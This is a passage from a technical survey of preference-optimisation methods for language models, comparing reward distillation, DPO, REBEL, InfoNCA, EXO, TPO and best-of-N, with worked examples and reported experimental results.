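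### The length-bias experiments

The main experiment tests what happens when preference data reward the wrong feature. Fisch and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues had used before them. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle then served as the true reward, so they could measure success without collecting new human judgments. It moderately favoured longer summaries, which won in 61% of pairs whose lengths differed by at least 10%.

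The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data. They varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the pairs in a set, in steps of ten percentage points. A model trained on a 20% set learns that shorter summaries are usually better, contrary to the oracle's tendency.

All the policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. The policies first learned from human-written summaries. The baselines were DPO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues that fits the same implicit gap for every labelled pair. IPO is a special case of distillation in which every preferred response scores 1 and every rejected response scores 0.

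Fisch and colleagues prove that when IPO gives every pair the same target gap, adding a comparison that agrees with the others can bring the two compared responses closer together. Suppose people prefer response 2 to response 1 and response 3 to response 2, and IPO fits a gap of 1 to each pair. Response 3 ends up 2 above response 1. Adding a comparison in which people prefer response 3 to response 1 reduces that gap to 4/3, even though it is further evidence that response 3 is better, because IPO now also fits this gap to 1. A reward model's score gaps can't conflict in this way, since the gap between responses 1 and 3 is always the sum of the other two.

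Fisch and colleagues compared these baselines with DPO plus the forward KL term and with three kinds of distillation. The first kind used a single reward model, the second added the KL term, and the third used five reward models with the KL term. They drew five subsets of each training set, in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained one reward model on each subset. They tried β from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants and a similar range of settings for IPO, and chose the settings that performed best on validation data.

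Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias, as measured by the oracle's average score. The differences between methods were as follows:

- When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three kinds of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The five-model version was generally the best.
- When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and was significantly better than DPO and IPO.
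- DPO with only the forward KL term had no advantage over the distilled versions, which suggests that matching the scores matters more than the extra penalty.

The five-model version seems to have worked because its reward models differed in how they scored length. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained to favour long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model did not improve results.

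This is good evidence that distillation can resist a known bias, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew that the bias involved length and built an ensemble that varied in that respect, whereas developers often don't know what is wrong with a dataset. The true reward was also a neural network, which is probably easier for a reward model to imitate than human judgment.

On data without an added bias, the gains were small. Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the responses. Against the starting model, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons, single-model distillation 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. They describe the improvements as "modest but consistent", though that hardly fits single-model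 distillation's tie with DPO.

### Other methods that fit the scores

Several groups proposed similar losses at about the same time. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the regression on new samples. Value-based calibration (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*) rescales the scores first. Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment, or APA (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*), works on individual tokens. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a framework, built by researchers at NVIDIA, that covers many such losses.

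*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), which accepts samples from any source. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), which does not use a reference model.

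| Method | Log-ratio measured from | What training fits | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Reference | Score gap | Fixed pairs |
| Value-based calibration | Starting model | Score gap divided by the prompt's spread of scores | Several per prompt from the starting model |
| REBEL | Previous round's policy | Score gap | Fresh pairs, or one fresh and one fixed |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation | Reference | Scaled score gap | Fixed or fresh |
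| APA | Starting model | Each token's estimated advantage | Fresh |
| AGRO | Reference | Equal penalised rewards | Fixed or fresh |
| DRDO | No reference | Score gap and preference label | Fixed pairs |

REBEL changes its reference repeatedly, as DeepSeek-R1 does, so T rounds at strength β have the same final target as a single round at β/T. Unless the reward includes a penalty for leaving the original model, the policy moves closer to the highest score with each round, so the number of rounds is part of the regularisation. Gao and colleagues also show that natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method, approximates REBEL.

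Mao and colleagues object that methods based only on order treat a pair of nearly equal responses like a pair of very different ones. Their loss uses the gap between two responses' scores but, like GRPO, divides it by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. This discards some of the information about size that the loss was meant to keep. With only two responses to a prompt, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the normalised gap is always 2 and only the order remains. With more responses, the loss preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but a prompt whose responses are all about equally good has as much influence as one whose responses differ widely.

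APA avoids computing Z by assuming that it equals 1. This shifts all the target log-probabilities at a given token position by the same amount. When the samples come from the current policy, the shift does not change the average gradient, for the same reason that a baseline does not change it in REINFORCE. With older samples, the approximation can matter. Zhu and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion parameters and found that, with the same number of samples, APA reached higher reward-model scores than PPO, with fewer sudden drops.

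Under the target policy, all responses to a prompt have the same penalised reward, β · log Z. AGRO therefore minimises half the variance of the penalised reward across responses to the same prompt. With a fixed sampling distribution, this loss equals the distillation loss up to a constant factor, because variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws.

DRDO drops the reference model, so the exponential formula no longer describes the policy that training should reach. Nath and colleagues object to the ensembles in the earlier work because ensembles must be constructed carefully. The length-bias experiment supports this objection, though the objection doesn't apply to distillation from a single reward model. They also point out that in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the two responses have equal scores. A reward model can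 give such responses a gap near zero, whereas DPO trains the policy to separate them if one is labelled as preferred. Nath and colleagues report that DRDO earned higher expected rewards than DPO and five-model distillation on UltraFeedback and TL;DR, and on average performed better with noisy preferences and unfamiliar inputs.

### Does it help to use the size of the gap?

The most direct test compares methods that differ only in whether they use the scores' sizes or their order. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with REBEL and with "iterative DPO", which draws fresh samples in the same way but tells the policy only which response scored higher. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones:

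| Method | Wins, 1.4B model | Wins, 2.8B model | KL from starting model, 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 42.7% | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 29.0 |

Using the sizes of the reward differences added about seven or eight points over iterative DPO. REBEL's lead over PPO is less clear, since its policies also moved slightly further from the starting model. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL's win rate was 78.1%, compared with 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO is a version of REINFORCE whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Gao and colleagues took the PPO and RLOO figures from other papers. In their own measurements on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL needed less time and memory than either method.

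Ordinary DPO moved the 2.8-billion-parameter model more than twice as far from its starting point as any other method. Its reward-model score matched PPO's, but it won far fewer comparisons. One would expect this from a loss that keeps widening the gaps indefinitely, though training on fixed pairs may also have contributed.

The advantage nearly disappeared in a second test. Gao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and another with one round of REBEL, both on the same best and worst of five responses to each prompt. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. The unadjusted rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, and the scores on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, were 34.5 and 34.0. Choosing the best and worst responses makes most gaps in reward score large, so knowing their exact size may help less. Two more rounds of REBEL raised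 the AlpacaEval results but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0.

REBEL's results against APA are also mixed. Both models were fine-tuned from OpenChat-3.5, which scored 7.69 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. REBEL scored 8.06 and APA scored 7.43. On AlpacaEval, REBEL scored higher than APA when the results were adjusted for length (17.3% to 14.7%) but lower when they were not (12.8% to 14.2%). Gao and colleagues evaluated a released APA model instead of training their own.

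Mao and colleagues likewise report that their method beat DPO and two other order-based methods, RRHF and SLiC, on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The largest controlled test points the other way. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their true reward was NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B reward model, which labelled the pairs and judged the results. Each fixed pair contained the highest-scoring response to a prompt and a random other one. The squared loss in the table is exactly the distillation loss when there are two responses per prompt. The percentages are wins over the starting model on held-out user prompts:

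| Loss | Samples | Source of scores | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Two, fixed | True reward | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| KL | Two, fixed | True reward | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared | Two, fixed | True reward | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KL | Four, fresh | True reward | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared | Four, fresh | True reward | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| KL | Four, fresh | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
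| Squared | Four, fresh | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

On fixed pairs, distillation with the squared loss did seven to ten points worse than DPO, even though it was trained on the exact scores. The 8B results are averages of three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but the 70B results come from single runs. The gap counts against a general claim that fitting the scores is better than learning from their order. It doesn't contradict the length-bias experiments, because Sun and colleagues used labels that agreed with the true reward, so there was no bias for DPO to learn.

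Some of the weakness may come from the squared error rather than from the use of scores. The KL loss in the table converts the explicit and implicit gaps into preference probabilities with the function σ and measures the KL divergence between them. Both losses have the same optimum, but the squared loss penalises large errors much more. In the example, the policy with a gap of 15.6 instead of 2 has a squared loss of 185 and a KL loss of 1.5. A few pairs with large errors can therefore dominate training under the squared loss. With two responses and fixed samples, the KL loss came close to DPO, which is the special case of the KL loss where every explicit gap is infinite.

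According to Sun and colleagues, NVIDIA used this KL form on fixed pairs when it trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. This shows that the approach is practical for a model nearly five times the size of the largest in their controlled test, but not that it outperformed the alternatives.

### Fresh samples and missing coverage

Regression on score gaps and reinforcement learning make the same update on average when the samples come from the current policy. Tang and colleagues prove this for AGRO's loss if the program treats the sampled responses as fixed when it differentiates. Sun and colleagues show that the squared loss on fresh samples is equivalent to RLOO. The choice between regression and reinforcement learning therefore matters mainly when the samples are old or come from another model.

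In that case regression has a theoretical advantage. Tang and colleagues simulated a small problem with samples from the reference policy. AGRO converged to π*, but an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not, because the gradients of the reward and the penalty no longer balance at π*. AGRO's guarantee requires the sampling distribution to give nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

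*REBEL* gives an estimate of what poor coverage can cost. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of a chosen comparison policy's expected reward by at most an amount of order

√(1/T) + √(M · ε)

where ε is the average squared error of the regression on its own samples, and M is the largest factor by which the comparison policy's probability for a response exceeds the sampling distribution's. If one response in each pair comes from the reference in the three-response example, M is 3.4 when the comparison policy is π* and 10 when it always answers C. If the sampling distribution never produces a response that the comparison policy uses, M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

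For long text, the bound is too loose to use as a forecast. If a policy makes each token of some 100-token response 1.2 times as likely, M is about 80 million. With ε = 0.01, the second term is then about 900, whereas scores usually differ by a few points. Still, the formula reflects a real risk that a model will fit the gaps well on its training responses and badly on those it later produces.

Fresh samples also help in experiments when the reward is reliable. Sun and colleagues found that, with four responses per prompt, moving from fixed to fresh samples raised the 70B model's win rate from 77.1% to 85.7% under the KL loss and from 76.1% to 78.5% under the squared loss. Drawing a new fixed dataset from the latest policy and training again also helped, and several such rounds narrowed the difference between the two approaches. Using four fixed responses instead of two made no consistent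 difference, so the source of the responses seems to matter more than their number.

Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With fresh samples, AGRO's fixed-sample gradient performed like an ordinary penalised policy gradient, as the theory predicts. Both raised test accuracy by about 4%, while a version that also accounts for how the policy affects its own sampling raised it by 7%. These results are averages over two runs.

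When all the samples came from the starting model, AGRO reached a better peak than the policy gradient, and training without a penalty collapsed. AGRO and the policy gradient differed little when half the samples in each batch were older. Tang and colleagues warn that training on old samples can still become unstable in extreme cases.

Fresh samples also expose the policy to the reward model's mistakes. When Sun and colleagues repeated their training with a reward model learned from the same preference data, the 70B model's win rate over its starting point fell to about 53%. The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true reward dropped. DPO on the fixed pairs, using the same preferences without a separate reward model, had a win rate of 81.7%. In this test, an inaccurate reward model hurt performance far more than limited coverage did.

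## Fitting the policy to reweighted samples

Developers cannot sample from π* directly, because that requires Z, so they cannot train a model on its samples in the ordinary supervised way. They can instead train on responses from the reference policy and give more weight to the high-scoring ones, because π* makes each response exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as the reference policy does.

### Weighting samples from the reference

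For each prompt, the training program draws K responses from π_ref, scores them and gives response i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

It then trains the policy to minimise −Σ_i w_i · log π(y_i|x), the usual supervised loss with each example weighted by w_i. Dividing by the sum over the K samples replaces dividing by Z.

As K grows, the average loss approaches −Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π(y|x). This equals KL(π*‖π) plus the entropy of π*, which training can't change. Fitting reweighted samples therefore minimises the forward KL divergence from the target, whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, KL(π‖π*). Both divergences are zero only when π = π*. Minimising the forward KL divergence from the target differs from using a forward KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference and so changes the target.

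With few samples, the weighted set can be far from π*. If K is 1, the only weight is 1 and the policy imitates the reference. In the three-response example at β = 1, two samples per prompt give A, B and C average weights of 0.471, 0.369 and 0.160, whereas π* is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). No weight can exceed 1, so K samples can't make a response more than K times as likely as under the reference. π* makes C 3.43 times as likely, so matching it takes at least four samples. A policy 10 nats from the reference, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, would take at least 22,000.

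### Sampling from the policy instead

An older method, distributional policy gradients, draws its samples from the policy in training. Parshakova and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Korbak and colleagues compare it with reinforcement learning. Each response gets the weight

W(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x)

and the parameters move in the direction E[(W(y) − Z) · ∇ log π(y|x)], which lowers the forward KL. When the example starts from the reference, the weights are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. As the policy approaches π*, all three approach Z, which is 2.154, and the updates stop.

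The formula has the same form as REINFORCE with W as the reward, but Korbak and colleagues point out that the method doesn't maximise the average of W. That average can't be increased, because it equals Z for every policy that can produce all the responses. They introduced Z as a baseline to subtract from W. Unlike an ordinary baseline, Z stays fixed as the policy changes, so they could estimate it from samples collected throughout training. In their experiments on controlling topic, sentiment and gender balance, subtracting the baseline made training more stable with small batches and helped the policy meet the constraints better.

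Khalifa and colleagues used the same family of updates for generative distributional control, which sets requirements for a model's output as a whole. Suppose 20% of the biographies a model writes are about women and a developer wants 50%. The closest distribution in KL that meets this requirement makes every biography of a woman 2.5 times as likely and every other biography 0.625 times as likely. A reward of β · log 4 for each biography of a woman gives exactly this target when training includes a KL penalty. The developer has to know the original 20% to choose this reward, and has to choose it again if the reference changes. Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation can't express such a goal because it scores one response at a time, but this is true only without a KL penalty.

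### Comparing samples with one another

The limit of K applies to methods that fit each response's probability separately. A loss that fits only the ratios between the sampled responses avoids it. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) derive such a loss from a guessing problem. One of K responses came from π* and the others came from the reference, and the task is to identify the one from π*. Given the scores, the chance that it is response i is exactly w_i. Their method, InfoNCA, trains the policy's log-ratios to give the same probabilities:

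−Σ_i w_i · log[ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j], where ρ_i = π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)

In practice, the loss also multiplies the log-ratios by a constant, so the target's β is the product of that constant and the β in the weights.

For C and A at β = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 2, as they do at π*. Pairs are therefore enough to reach π*, provided they link all the responses. With two responses, this is the KL loss that Sun and colleagues tested against DPO. If the β in the weights goes to zero, the higher-scoring response gets all the weight and the loss becomes the DPO loss.

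InfoNCA also inherits a weakness from DPO. It depends only on ratios, so the probabilities of all the sampled responses can fall together. Chen and colleagues propose a second loss, NCA, that asks of each response separately whether it came from π* or from the reference:

−Σ_i [w_i · log σ(log ρ_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−log ρ_i)]

The first term pushes a response's probability up and the second pushes it down. If each response appears in only one group and the model can adjust them independently, the two terms balance at ρ_i = K · w_i. A response with a weight above 1/K therefore ends above its reference probability. In a preference pair, where the weights are 1 and 0, the preferred response stops at twice its reference probability, but the rejected one can keep falling towards zero. Since no weight exceeds 1, the balance point is again at most K.

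Chen and colleagues tested both losses on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using data with several scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. In direct comparisons with DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA 59.4%. A version of DPO that used three pairs per prompt instead of one won 58.1%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from using more of the responses.

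### When the model can't represent the target

Forward and reverse KL favour different errors when a network can't reproduce π* exactly. Suppose a model answers an invitation with two words. The target gives "yes, gladly" and "no, sorry" a probability of 0.49 each, and gives the contradictory replies "yes, sorry" and "no, gladly" 0.01 each. The model chooses each word independently, so it can't make the second word agree with the first. Its best approximations are:

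| Policy | "Yes, gladly" | "No, sorry" | Contradictory replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Lowest forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lowest reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.0006 | 0.047 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for neglecting either good reply, so the best fit keeps both but contradicts itself half the time. Reverse KL heavily penalises replies that the target rarely produces, so the best fit either almost always accepts the invitation or almost always declines it, and the two options fit equally well.

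A real language model would have no trouble here, because it chooses the second word after seeing the first. But some mismatch is likely. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, cite a proof that models generating one token at a time can't represent every distribution defined by a score on the whole text. They argue that reverse KL is the better choice for such models because users see individual responses, each of which should be good.

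Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), draws K responses from the starting model. It computes the same two sets of probabilities as InfoNCA, one from the scores and one from the policy's log-ratios, but minimises the KL divergence between them in the other direction. They prove that, as K grows, EXO's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the penalised objective J, even for a network that can't represent π*. EXO can compute its gradient from stored samples, so training doesn't need new ones at every step.

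They also describe DPO as minimising forward KL, but they prove this only for a generalised DPO that has the same form as InfoNCA, with many responses per prompt and labels weighted by exp(r/β). Ordinary DPO uses only two responses per prompt and a single choice between them.

In the main test, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those of the starting model and with the summaries that people had preferred in the dataset. All four methods used the same learned reward model:

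| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against preferred summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalised DPO (forward KL) | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| EXO (reverse KL) | 88.5% | 64.0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, and those two methods differ mainly in the direction of the KL. In a smaller experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, the forward version also did worse with eight responses per prompt than with four, although more responses should give a better estimate of the forward KL. But these tests measure the quality of single outputs, so they don't capture any variety that forward KL preserves.

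In a second, less informative comparison, EXO and DPO were trained on preference pairs without a reward model. EXO won 55.0% of the time against the preferred summaries and DPO won 30.5%. But EXO has to smooth the labels to keep the reverse KL finite, so it treats the preferred response as correct with probability 1 − ε. This gives every pair a finite target gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), about 4.6 when ε is 0.01, whereas DPO's gap has no limit. Some of EXO's advantage may come from this finite target instead of the direction of the KL.

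### Target Policy Optimization

*Target Policy Optimization* (TPO) uses the forward direction but moves the policy towards a nearby target in each round. At the start of a round, the training program saves the current policy as π_old, draws K candidate responses from it and scores them. It then standardises the scores within the group, as GRPO does, to get u_i. If all the scores are equal, every u_i is zero.

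The program then considers only the K candidates. It rescales their probabilities under π_old to add up to one, calls them p_old,i, and computes a target

q_i = p_old,i · exp(u_i/η) / Σ_j p_old,j · exp(u_j/η)

where η, normally 1, plays the part of β. This is the familiar exponential formula, restricted to the candidates and with π_old as the reference. Finally, the program holds q fixed and minimises the cross-entropy −Σ_i q_i · log p_i, where p_i is candidate i's rescaled probability under the policy in training. The gradient with respect to the candidates' log-probabilities is p − q, so it vanishes when the policy matches the target.

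Suppose a group contains A, B and C once each, π_old is the reference, and the program uses the raw scores with η = 1. Then q is π*, and the first gradient is (0.321, −0.079, −0.243). Training moves against the gradient, so A becomes less likely and C gets the largest push upwards. The first step of penalised reinforcement learning pushed B and C up equally, by 0.15 each, because C's low probability offset its high score. After three updates of the same size towards the fixed target, C's probability is 0.224, compared with 0.184 for the policy gradient.

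Distributional policy gradients would take the same first step, multiplied by Z. TPO's new elements are the restriction to a group, which makes the normaliser easy to compute, and the standardised scores.

Standardising removes the need to tune η to the scale of the reward model, but it also changes the target. In the example, the scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and q becomes (0.216, 0.367, 0.417), the target for β = 0.82. With pass/fail rewards, the strength of the reweighting depends on the size of the group. The target multiplies the odds of a single success against each failure by about 21 in a group of 8 candidates and by about 3,200 in a group of 64. *Target Policy Optimization* acknowledges a related problem, that a group in which one candidate scores 0.001 and the rest score 0 gets just as sharp a target as a group with a clear success.

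The anchor, π_old, changes every round, so the target does too. If each round in the example reached its target with raw scores and η = 1, C's probability would be 0.343 after one round, 0.660 after two and 0.859 after three. As with REBEL, repeated rounds have the same effect as lowering β, here to 1/2 after two rounds and 1/3 after three, unless the developer adds a penalty for moving the policy away from the original model.

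Long responses may also weaken the update. A candidate's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long candidates for the same prompt can easily differ by 20 nats. If a group of two contains a correct response that is 20 nats less likely than a wrong one, the correct response's rescaled probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Standardised scores multiply its odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so p and q are both still close to zero and the gradient is tiny. The update is strong only when good and bad candidates have similar probabilities, as they do in the small tasks that provide most of the evidence for TPO.

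### Tests with rare rewards

In the hardest of these tasks, a two-layer transformer reads a sequence of H binary tokens and has to write out a transformed version, such as the sequence reversed. It earns a reward only if every token is right. A model that guesses is right once in 1,024 attempts when H is 10. The table gives the percentage of wrong sequences after training on the same number of prompts, with eight candidates per prompt for TPO and GRPO and one for PPO:

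| Tokens in the sequence (H) | TPO | GRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 30.0 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 50.4 | over 95 |

PPO generates fewer responses under this rule. When every method generated the same number, TPO still had the lowest error at each length, though its error at H = 10 rose to 19.0%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

*Target Policy Optimization* also removes parts of the method one at a time. At H = 10, the full version has an error of 7.4%, and every reduced version has an error above 99%. One reduced version drops the anchor, so q_i is proportional to exp(u_i) alone. The definition of the target suggests that this version fails because of groups in which all eight candidates are wrong. At H = 10, a model that guesses produces such a group 99% of the time. In these groups, every u_i is zero. With the anchor, q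 equals p_old and the group has no effect on the first update. Without it, q is uniform, and training pulls the policy towards giving the eight wrong answers equal probability.

Another reduced version keeps the candidates and the standardised scores but uses them in an ordinary policy gradient. It did worst of all, which is the best evidence that fitting a target is useful in itself.

The paper's explanation of this advantage is less well supported. The paper finds that TPO's gradient shrinks to nearly zero during training while GRPO's doesn't, and attributes this to TPO's gradient vanishing at the target. But the measurement comes from the first pass over each new batch, when the policy still equals π_old and so hasn't moved towards the new target. TPO's gradient is small at that point mainly because almost all the candidates are correct. GRPO had stopped improving at an error of 12.7%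 in this test, so its groups still contained both successes and failures.

Some of GRPO's weakness also comes from its settings. In a test with H = 8 and 32 candidates, TPO's error stayed below 2.3% whether training passed over each batch once or 16 times. GRPO's error was 37.6% with two passes, 6.3% with four (the number used in the main tests) and 1.1% with 16. TPO seems to need less tuning, but GRPO came much closer to it when well tuned.

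The language-model experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 16 candidates per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended with about 85–87% accuracy on test problems. On graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, GRPO's score with the Qwen model stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO's reached about 0.96. With the DeepSeek model, GRPO scored 0.81 and TPO 0.96. The pattern was the same on a set of logic puzzles. These puzzle scores come from training, not from separate tests, and the paper leaves open whether the advantage lasts in larger models.

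Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy and its target are close, so TPO's success with forward KL is compatible with the results for EXO. TPO draws new samples every round and aims at a target close to the current policy. In EXO's comparisons, the policy is trained to match π*, which is further away, using samples from the starting model, so the choice between forward and reverse KL matters more.

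### Best-of-N as a target

Keeping the best of N samples involves no training, but it defines a distribution that a model can learn by imitating the selected samples. In the three-response example, best-of-2 returns A only if both samples are A, which has probability 0.36. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which has probability 0.19, and B otherwise.

Best-of-2 thus gives (0.36, 0.45, 0.19), with a mean reward of 0.83 and a KL divergence of 0.121 from the reference. The exponential target with the same mean reward is (0.400, 0.371, 0.230), at β = 1.62, and its divergence is 0.107. This is lower because the exponential target has the smallest reverse KL of any policy with that mean reward. With N = 4, the mean reward is 1.21, and the divergence is 0.522 for best-of-4 and 0.465 for the exponential target.

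The two are close because they have the same exponential form. Let u be the proportion of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties are rare, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N · u^(N−1), which equals N · exp((N − 1) · log u). This is the exponential formula with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N is therefore an exact target policy for a reward that depends only on how the response ranks, so unlike the ordinary target, it doesn't change when the scores are doubled.

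The same formula gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or 8.2 nats for N = 10,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so the compute needed for best-of-N grows quickly. Training a model to imitate the winning samples moves this sampling from inference to training, but the resulting policy then depends again on how well the model fits them.

### How close trained policies come to the optimum

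Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close real methods come to their estimated curve of the best possible reward at each KL divergence. They used the same two tasks as in their tests of the estimators, with Pythia-1B for summaries and Zephyr-7B for safety. For PPO and GRPO, they tried 13 to 15 settings on each task. The table shows the largest gain in reward-model score within the range of divergences that the curve covers, up to 7.96 nats for summaries and 9.14 for safety:

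| Method | Summaries | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated optimum | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-N, N up to 10,000 | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| Best GRPO run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| Best PPO run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the curve at every divergence, while the reinforcement learning runs stayed well below it. The best of these runs achieved between 55% and 77% of the largest possible gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues omitted the two PPO runs with the highest gains on summaries from their main plot because the measurements were noisy, so the plot shows PPO with a gain of 0.187.

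The agreement at the top of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. When β is very small, the estimate puts nearly all its weight on the best of its 10,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-10,000 also returns the best of 10,000 samples, so the two rewards must nearly coincide even if the true optimum is higher. Lower on the curve, where the estimate doesn't depend on a few samples, the agreement is informative and is consistent with the close relationship between the two formulas.

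The shortfall of PPO and GRPO is too large to be an error in the estimate, which is more likely to be too low than too high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take it as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning methods, but two tasks and two fairly small models aren't enough to establish that. Training also has to adjust one set of parameters to do well on unseen prompts, whereas best-of-N searches afresh for every prompt. And the target of GRPO in its usual form isn't exactly π*, because dividing by the standard deviation and putting k3 in the loss both change it, though that can't explain why PPO did even worse.

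EXO's results suggest that training can do better than it did in these runs. In GPT-4's judgment, EXO's summaries won slightly more often than best-of-128's, while PPO's won less often. But win rates don't show how far a policy has moved, and best-of-128 is less than 4 nats from the reference. EXO could have moved much further to match it, in which case it would still be below the curve. In the sentiment experiment, Ji and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence and found that EXO got a higher reward than PPO and DPO at the same distance from the starting model, but they didn't compare it with the theoretical optimum.

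## How the penalty and the reference change the target

The target policy depends on the reward model, the penalty and the reference, and a developer chooses the last two. The table below shows the effect of changing only the penalty. It uses the three responses from the earlier sections, which have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. β is 1 throughout, H is the entropy, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

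| Penalty | Target policy | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL, β · KL(π‖π_ref) | π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 |
| Entropy bonus, −β · H(π) | exp(r/β) / Z | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| Forward KL, β · KL(π_ref‖π) | β · π_ref / (λ − r) | 0.272, 0.248, 0.480 |
| Chi-squared, β · χ²(π‖π_ref) | π_ref · max(0, (r − λ)/β) | 0.300, 0.450, 0.250 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | π_ref · z, where z + log z = (r − λ)/β | 0.446, 0.370, 0.184 |

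Equal values of β don't make these penalties equally strong, so the table can't show which is best. It does show how much the target depends on the penalty, since C is by far the most likely response in the second row and the least likely in the last.

### What the KL penalty keeps from the reference

Labellers prefer C to A 88% of the time, but the reverse KL target at β = 1 produces C in only 55% of the cases where it produces one of the two, because the reference gives A a higher probability than C.

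Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. For prompts whose answer depends on taste or opinion, they want the policy to match the preferences in the reward model, with π = exp(r)/Σ exp(r). If 51% of people prefer one drink and 49% another, the model should suggest each about equally often. The KL penalty prevents this whenever the reference favours one response over another. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer one response, but the reference makes the other 1,000 times as likely. The target still makes the less popular response 135 times as likely. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one response almost disappears, preference collapse.

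The distortion comes from the reference, so a perfect reward model wouldn't remove it. Stopping training early wouldn't either, because training would still have moved the policy towards the same target.

They then work out which penalty would give the target they want. Suppose the objective is the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R depends only on the response's own probability. At the maximum, the rate at which the objective changes with π(y), which is r + R + π · R′, must be the same for every response. For the maximum to be at π ∝ exp(r), r must equal log π plus a constant, so R + π · R′ must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of π · R, and integrating gives

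R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

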